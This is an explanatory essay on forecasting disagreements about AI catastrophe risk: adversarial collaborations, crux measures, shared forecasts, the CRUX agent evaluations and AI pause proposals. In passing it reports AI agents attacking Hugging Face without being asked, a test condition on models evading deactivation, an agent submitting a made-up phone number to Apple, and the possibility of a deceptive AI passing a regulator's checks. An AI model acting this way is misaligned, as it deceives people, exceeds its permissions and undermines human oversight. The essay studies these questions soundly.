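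The same law limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

*Value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn from a crux. It uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. Moving from an old probability *q* to a new one *p* improves the expected score, if *p* is right, by

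D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The value of information is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)).

For Alice, using base-10 logarithms, this comes to 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. An infallible oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% as much. That percentage was typical of the concerned group's better questions.

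The answer to a question can also leave a forecaster's estimate of AI risk unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code, *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to a set of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks by 2030, but would keep her estimate of catastrophe at 3% if they happened.

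*Value of discrimination* measures how far a crux should bring two people together. It equals their present disagreement, measured as the sum of D in both directions, minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. The researchers weighted the two possible answers using the geometric mean of the two people's odds on the crux (the square root of their product). A positive value means the pair should converge, and a negative value means they should move further apart.

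Two people can expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink even if neither expects their own forecast to move in a particular direction. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 41% if some event happens and 1% if it doesn't. The first gives the event a 50% chance, so her forecast is 0.5 × 41 + 0.5 × 1, or 21%. The second gives it a 5% chance, so his is 0.05 × 41 + 0.95 × 1, or 3%. Once they learn whether the event happened, they will both forecast 41% or both forecast 1%. Until then, each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, but she expects his to rise and he expects hers to fall. An ideal crux is a question of this kind, where people disagree about what will happen but agree on what the risk would be in each case.

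### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The study's strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question, in one of two wordings, was expected to narrow the disagreement more than any other.

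Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair whose expected convergence was the median, a concerned participant they call Yael and a sceptic they call Blake:

| | Chance of the METR finding | Catastrophe: forecast now | If METR finds it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

Their gap is now 22.7 points. It would grow to about 30 points if the finding came and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. Their combined odds give the finding a 22% chance, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, roughly 1 point or 4.6% smaller than today's. On the logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert into 1.2 points.

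Even that small convergence depends on whose odds are right. By Yael's odds, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. By Blake's, it falls to 20.9, because he thinks the finding Yael is waiting for will probably not appear by 2030 and she will then lower her forecast. Either answer would move both forecasts in the same direction, and Yael's much further than Blake's, so the two will not meet in the middle.

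The crux is weak mainly because Blake and Yael disagree about what the finding would mean. Blake would hardly react to it, and Yael would still be near 20% without it. In the ideal example, both people would have reacted identically. A single question about 2030 is unlikely to do much better for a pair like this unless it changes what one of them thinks follows from dangerous capabilities. Several smaller cruxes together might close more of the gap, but the researchers didn't ask for forecasts that combined them.

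Some sceptics would have reacted far more than Blake. One would have raised their estimate from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that an AI able to copy itself and hide would be like a virus nobody could hunt down. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile AI with these abilities would hide them, so one that displayed them in a test would probably be well aligned.

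It is unclear whether the METR condition has been met. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, which gave sceptics the kind of real-world demonstration many had wanted, but a break-in doesn't show that a model can survive attempts to shut it down. The condition's wording is also open to interpretation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the best models need specialised hardware, so one reading of the third condition would require an escaped model to do work that takes a team of human engineers.

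Most questions about AI's abilities were weak cruxes. One asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median forecast was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. The median sceptic would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answer, and the median concerned participant would learn only 0.3% as much as from an oracle. People who disagree about AI risk often argue about how capable AI will become, but the participants' forecasts imply that settling that question may do little to settle their disagreement about risk.

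Economic growth was the most informative subject for the concerned group, giving the median member 8.9% of the information an oracle would, but learning the answer was expected to push the typical pair of concerned and sceptical participants further apart. The concerned participants gave a median 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would mean more danger, eight said less and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, a concerned participant, would have raised his estimate of the risk to 60%, because economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella, also concerned, would have lowered hers to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so growth that fast would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

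Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median member rated this 2.4% as informative as an oracle, while the median sceptic rated it uninformative. The sceptics would have learned most from superforecasters raising their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects an expectation of new evidence rather than deference, since if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, there is probably some new evidence that would convince you too. Even so, persuading one group's experts would do little to persuade the other group.

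### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups also differed about the longer run, but less about whether AI would turn out badly than about when. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. A participant then suggested a survey on a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the typical country, which stood at about 5.7 at the time. These were the median forecasts:

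| At least one such outcome because of AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(Medians needn't add up to 100%, because a different person may be in the middle of each row.)

Over the full thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned put it at 40%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. This usefully corrects the idea that the sceptics think AI is harmless. Several called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

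But there is less agreement than the two percentages suggest. The list includes people deliberately using AI to build a surveillance state, which someone can fear without believing that AI systems will develop dangerous goals of their own. On whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% and about 0.02%. A government deciding what to do this decade will also care a great deal whether most of the danger comes before 2100 or after 2200.

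The survey did show more precisely where the groups disagree. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450 and three sceptics said "never". The sceptics gave several reasons why this would take so long even after AI had overtaken people at most mental work. A few important tasks might need humans for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars. Machines would need physical as well as mental skills to control resources. People might also decide not to use the most powerful systems widely, which the median sceptic gave a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 4%. Researchers could study each of these reasons, which were not obvious from comparing the estimates of 0.1% and 25%.

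### What counts as an extraordinary claim

The last explanation was that the groups reasoned differently about the future in general. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics doubted that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within 77 years, while the concerned group doubted that people would keep living safely beside something more intelligent than they are, given how many large animals had disappeared after humans arrived.

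Teshi, a concerned participant, described the difference as whether people expect success or failure by default. Sceptics list the steps that must all happen before humanity dies out and multiply their probabilities. With four steps at 30% each, the risk is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Concerned people list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With four of these at 80% each, the chance of survival is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the risk is 59%. Which estimate is more accurate depends on which list describes the world better and on whether the steps are independent, since an AI that manages the first may be much more likely to manage the rest.

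This would explain why the discussions so often stalled. The sceptics kept answering specific arguments by saying that long-term prediction is hard, and the concerned group couldn't always say exactly how a threat would unfold. It also makes the omission in the sceptics' summary look more serious, because their opponents' reasoning started from "many things must go right" rather than treating it as one more argument.

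This explanation has the weakest support of the four. It comes from the researchers' reading of the participants' comments, and they say they don't know why the groups reason so differently. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that before calling a taste for long theoretical arguments a worldview, one has to check whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only on AI, it might be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that no technology has wiped out humanity so far, while anyone who predicts a break with the past needs several steps to explain how it would happen. The researchers would like to run a similar study on an unrelated dispute, which could help distinguish these possibilities.

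### How far to trust the result

The sample of twenty-two people was small, which weakens some findings more than others. To check the ranking of cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new random groups of eleven from their participants. The concerned group's best questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. The finding that the two sides failed to converge is more reliable, because if either side's arguments had been enough to persuade most thoughtful opponents within eight weeks, the change would probably have shown up even in a group of eleven.

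The crux measures depend on conditional forecasts, which look fragile. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. With ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said that such events would raise the risk to 37%. With an hour, the median participant said 17%, which was lower than the group's ordinary forecast. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because policymakers had started paying attention.

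A common objection is that the sceptics were mostly not AI specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives this some support because it found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. But their lack of worry could explain their unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety. The 2023 study is a better test of whether learning the arguments creates concern, because the sceptics spent about 80 hours on them. Their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. Still, eighty hours doesn't make anyone an expert, and the sceptics included only two specialists, too few to show whether specialists would have reacted differently.

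The concerned participants were recruited largely through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism movement. The researchers wanted people who could argue well for concern, partly because of complaints that the 2022 tournament had lacked them. That was reasonable for a debate, but it means the group's 25% doesn't represent the views of AI specialists in general, and it may have made the group harder to persuade. One forum reader argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake than superforecasters, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. The concerned participants also put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics, so the study was a more thorough test of whether sceptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned participants could.

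No comparison group followed the news for those two months without debating. Given the reasons people gave, such a group might well have lowered its forecasts by just as much. The organisers had also picked people whose views were far apart, and extreme first answers tend to become a little less extreme when people are asked again. Both problems make the small convergence even weaker evidence that debate worked.

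Finally, all the contact was remote. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether a smaller group of people who work especially well together would get further with more time, research help and meetings in person. They might, given that Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein needed six or seven years to agree on when to trust intuition, and nobody has tried anything comparable on AI risk. But the organisers had already chosen people for being collaborative, and paid them to listen. Critics who think the field is dishonest, or who object to the companies rather than the forecasts, would start from a much less promising position.

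## Whether opponents who agree are also right

Superforecasters and AI specialists still disagreed widely about extinction at the end of the 2022 tournament, and nobody can score those forecasts yet. But the tournament also included short-term questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared those answers with the forecasts.

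### Who forecast better

Four of the questions concerned tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the result that occurred:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
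| Gold-level score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four tests, but one surprise, the fast improvement of language models, probably explains all four results. If it counts only once, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, which is a fairly mild reason to prefer them on AI. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the four results as independent.

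Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

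Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it may seem, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

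Forecasters' short-term accuracy also had no clear connection with how worried they were about extinction. Sceptics therefore can't use the superforecasters' record as a reason to trust their low estimate of the danger, and worried people can't treat the olympiad result as evidence that the danger is high. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

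### What averaging can and can't do

The most accurate forecasts in the tournament came from taking the median of the participants' forecasts, which didn't require anyone to persuade anyone else. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because many mistakes cancel out.

Suppose one person gives an event a 30% chance, another gives it 70%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.49 and 0.09, an average of 0.29. The average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. The improvement of 0.04 equals the spread of the forecasts, measured as their average squared distance from 50% (0.2² = 0.04). If the event doesn't happen, the two people swap scores and the improvement is the same.

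The same is true for any number of forecasters. Call their forecasts *p*, the average forecast *m*, and the outcome *x*, which is 1 or 0. Then

average of (*p* − *x*)² = (*m* − *x*)² + average of (*p* − *m*)².

This follows from writing *p* − *x* as (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *x*), squaring it, and averaging over the forecasters. The cross term disappears because distances from an average add up to zero. The average of (*p* − *m*)² can't be negative, so the averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. It can score worse than the best of them, as it does here, where the person who said 70% scored 0.09. Averaging is therefore useful to people who can't tell beforehand which forecaster to trust.

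Averaging the two groups' forecasts does almost nothing to reduce an error they share, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. For the olympiad, the average of the experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3% is 5.45%, which scores 0.894. The two groups' separate scores average 0.895. Both groups also erred in the same direction on hydrogen. The average of their forecasts, $4.00, misses the true price by $3.50, which is exactly the average of their separate misses.

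For small probabilities, the choice of average also matters a lot. At the end of the 2023 debate, the median concerned participant gave an AI catastrophe a 20% chance and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, which has a similar guarantee under the logarithmic score, gives 1.7%. Switching between these two methods changes the estimate more than eight weeks of argument changed either group's median.

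### An essay by both camps

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The attendees included Thomas Larsen, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. They tried to find near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

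Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both camps, and Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Kapoor and Narayanan revised it until they agreed that it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Carlini's role resembled an arbiter's in an adversarial collaboration, except that the two sides were writing down what they already agreed on and had no experiment to run.

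Of the essay's 11 points, the first five are mostly forecasts and the other six mostly concern policy. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the essay uses for AI systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything those people can, faster and more cheaply. Both camps expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and agreed that strong AGI would be far from normal if it came soon.

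That second point is useful because it commits Narayanan and Kapoor to a test, and proponents of a theory seldom state one so plainly. They accepted that their view of AI will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years.

The agreement on dates was more fragile. Both camps said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely". When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, so Kokotajlo could not have agreed with that statement then. By November their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, partly because of new evidence and partly because they had improved their forecasting model. Kokotajlo's dates for related milestones have since moved earlier again, so the two camps may have been closest when they wrote the essay.

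### The forecast that failed early

The essay's forecasts have fared unevenly in the 13 months since:

| Shared forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| Before strong AGI, research will speed up, but not dramatically | Doubtful |
| Before strong AGI, AI will not work on its own for long periods | Agents already work for days, with mixed results |
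| In early 2029, AI will still be unable to discover new science independently | Overtaken in mathematics |
| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Too early to say |
| By the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Too early to say |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Too early to say |

Events made the forecast about new science obsolete more than two years before its deadline. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Fortune, 2026). In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical findings. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, quotes the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin: "They have annihilated my field of research." In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's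 AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

One can defend the forecast by reading "independently" strictly. People chose the famous problems, and Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis alongside Claude. When agents choose their own questions, the results are much less impressive. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that produced five complete papers this way. AI reviewers rated them at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and gave them low ratings for novelty. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight reported in October that AI made mathematical work only about 50% more productive,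 because it was good at some steps and still bad at others. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject instead of what will happen to it. That advice makes sense only if people still have some say over which mathematics gets done.

Even so, few people who read in 2025 that AI would not discover new science by 2029 can have expected it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. The strict reading preserves the prediction's wording only by discarding most of what the prediction led readers to expect.

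The forecast about research speed also looks doubtful. Both camps ruled out a dramatic acceleration before strong AGI, but only a year later Anthropic's share filing included a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*). Anthropic's definition may not match the essay's, and companies have legal reasons to mention every risk in such filings.

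In an adversarial collaboration, each side looks for a test that the other's theory might fail, but neither has a reason to test what both believe. A workshop that collects points of agreement will therefore collect shared mistakes along with shared knowledge, and the participants are unlikely to object to either.

The essay's wording also made agreement easier. Its contributors believed it was "possible" that AI would soon match experts on the benchmarks, and none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't book a flight reliably in 2029. Almost any outcome would fit these statements. The statement about new science was unusually definite, so readers can tell it was wrong. If each contributor had put a probability on every forecast, the essay might have revealed some of the disagreements the workshop looked for.

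### Agreeing on policy

The failed forecast does little to weaken the essay's recommendations, which both camps chose because they seemed sensible in any plausible future. They want more research on alignment, which they agree is unsolved, and they want people to keep current AI systems from controlling critical infrastructure or making important decisions alone. They want companies to be open about their safety measures and allow independent audits, and they want governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both camps think spreading AI products through the economy is generally good. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to speed up their own research, and Anthropic's filing has made that advice more urgent.

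Recommendations that both camps accept can still be wrong, and a Brier score won't show it. To judge a recommendation for audits, someone has to compare what an audit costs with what it finds, and the essay estimates neither. The two camps also still disagree about whether other controls could contain AI systems far more capable than people if alignment failed. A government with a fixed budget would have to decide who is right about that before it could divide the money between alignment and everything else.

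The two camps also do not cover the whole range of opinion. Many AI ethics researchers would probably dispute that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and none of them was asked to sign.

### CRUX

At the end of the essay, both camps said they wanted measurements that would show early which future was coming, and that they were already working on some together.

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan launched the CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Companies can train on any task precise enough to mark automatically, so high scores may exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. A capable agent may also fail because of something trivial, such as a website's check for robots. CRUX instead gives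 agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings, lets people help with incidental obstacles, and examines the logs to see what the agents did.

In the first experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to publish an iPhone app. It wrote a simple breathing exercise app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details it already had. It also gave Apple a made-up phone number, which nobody noticed at the time. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on making and submitting the app. Most of the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. The team warned Apple a month before publishing, since spammers could do this thousands of times.

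The second experiment bears directly on the dispute about AI that improves AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents could not have looked up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that developers can adjust separately. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data, such as medical records, becomes less accurate because the data has changed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented computing power for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same problems, then graded the results.

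The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, much like the researchers' own first attempts, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and quickly dropped them. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused.

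The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents almost without help. Before the experiment, the median forecast among 12 of the project's collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, which looks sensible in hindsight. But the agents did not get stuck in a loop of errors, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered that question had expected them to. Seven of 11 also expected them to cherry-pick results, but the agents abandoned their more attractive claims when the data went against them.

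### Who is missing from CRUX

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are not members of CRUX, though its name suggests a joint project between the two camps. None of them is listed among the 17 people who launched it, the contributors to the second study or the collaborators who made predictions. The launch essay thanks Kokotajlo for conversations that informed the project and Carlini for comments on the first task. Both were consulted, but neither had a say over which results would count against whom.

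The second study would have benefited from an opponent. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design and their reading of the results. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and one core team member had co-written one of the original papers. The team tried to limit these problems with practice runs, by publishing its records, and by repeating one task with an OpenAI model, which failed in similar ways. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had restricted that model's abilities in AI research.

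Meanwhile, the other camp relied on a different test. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's co-authors cites preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments. Each camp ended the summer with a result that suited it, and both results could be correct, because P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers while CRUX used open questions and an older model.

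Daniel Kahneman argued for joint studies because he thought researchers working alone tend to pick experiments likely to support their view. In a joint study, the two camps could have run both kinds of task on the same model and predicted the results beforehand. They would also have had to decide which kind matters more for speeding up AI research. Kirgis and colleagues concede that open-ended research may not be the bottleneck, and they have invited opponents to collaborate on the next round.

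### Who has changed their mind

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, shows how opinion has moved among people who were not part of either camp. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

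| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in the tournament, moved furthest. About half the gap between them and the experts closed in nine months, probably because both groups were watching the same news. Most individuals hardly changed, with 74% of the experts and superforecasters staying within one level of their first answer. Another 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one level.

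On AGI the two groups have even changed places. The median expert now expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it comes before 2100 at all. (The question asks when most panel members will agree that AGI exists, so these are forecasts of a vote.)

This agreement is less reassuring because the panel's recent forecasts erred in the same direction. Members also predicted the longest software task on which an AI model would succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the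 end of 2030. A model reached it soon after the survey closed. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

The mathematical results fit the same pattern. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. Spread evenly over the 15 years, that would be a 4% chance in the first year.

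It would be safer to correct for this only on the kind of question where the panel has a record, such as benchmark scores, and to leave its forecasts about jobs or extinction alone. Moving every forecast about AI to earlier dates could overcorrect. On the tournament's climate questions, the same kinds of people expected too much progress, and Team B overshot when it corrected for past underestimates of Soviet forces.

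Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their views in both directions. In their summer update, they judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. They also listed misses. Public attention to AI had not grown as they had predicted, at least on their chosen measure. They saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, and they doubted that American companies were as secure as the scenario had assumed.

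Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods gave nearly the same date for the automation of coding. One extrapolated METR's task lengths, another the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and the third the revenue of AI companies. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing beliefs. The methods can therefore share an error even though they agree, as can two opposing camps.

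Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their main thesis very little. In November 2026, after OpenAI's mathematical results, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" there, but still expected people and institutions to set the pace of its effects.

Some critics will see this as evasion. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then say that nobody ever denied it and name a new test. That charge would be fair against anyone who now claims to have expected the mathematical results. It is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about institutions, because they made it in April 2025 and even a remarkable proof does not test it. The condition they accepted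 in the joint essay will test that claim by 2035.

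## What engagement can settle in disputes over pausing AI

Long before 2035, governments and AI companies will have to decide how fast to develop AI. A pause proposal would halt or limit the development of more capable AI, either for a time or until certain conditions are met. To judge one, people have to forecast how dangerous AI would be without it and whether companies and rival countries would comply. They also have to decide how much weight to give the people who would benefit from having better AI sooner. People on opposing sides can test some of the forecasts together, but they can't determine by experiment how many of today's patients should wait longer for a cure so that everyone faces less risk.

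### Stop, slow down, carry on or leave it to the courts

Some people want development to stop until someone can show it is safe to continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares an AI company to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 isn't enough because the driver still can't see the edge. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also called for a pause in November, until alignment and security are in a much better state. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

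Others want to slow AI development under common rules, which they call pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, thinks the odds of disaster depend on how carefully companies build AI and how governments oversee it, rather than being fixed. He therefore wants both to have time to do this well, but he calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

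People who oppose any slowdown say that delay would lead to avoidable deaths or let a rival country take the lead. Amodei takes both points seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei warned in September that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. He differs from opponents of a slowdown mainly in how dangerous he thinks it is to build AI at full speed.

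David Sacks, who advises President Trump, objects to the rules. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping the law to protect themselves from competitors (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he had said that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thinks the fear is excessive: "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

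### What people meant by a pause in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. About 30,000 people signed it. Six months later the work was continuing, and the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was putting his hopes in a British summit. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, the investor Reid Hoffman accused the people who wrote the letter of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

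That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism invited people to debate on the Effective Altruism Forum whether to pause AI. The format was loosely based on Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which writers answer each other's essays, according to *AI Pause Debate Week*, the introduction to the series. The participants were forecasters, campaigners and people who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. They included Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company.

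Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, found that they did not agree on what a pause was. He sorted the proposals into four kinds:

| Kind of pause | What would happen | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Companies stop for six months or so | They need about that long to prepare their next big model anyway |
| Surgical | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead lasts | Nobody may recognise the moment or know how long the lead is |
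| Regulatory | Development stops until a regulator is ready to examine each advanced model | A deceptive AI might pass the examination |
| Total | Nobody builds more capable AI, for decades if possible | Better chips and methods may eventually let people train it on a laptop |

A fifth group wanted no pause. Nobody would argue for the simple pause, although the letter had called for one and many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander attributes this to the letter being a compromise, which people signed to support whichever stronger or more careful proposal they preferred.

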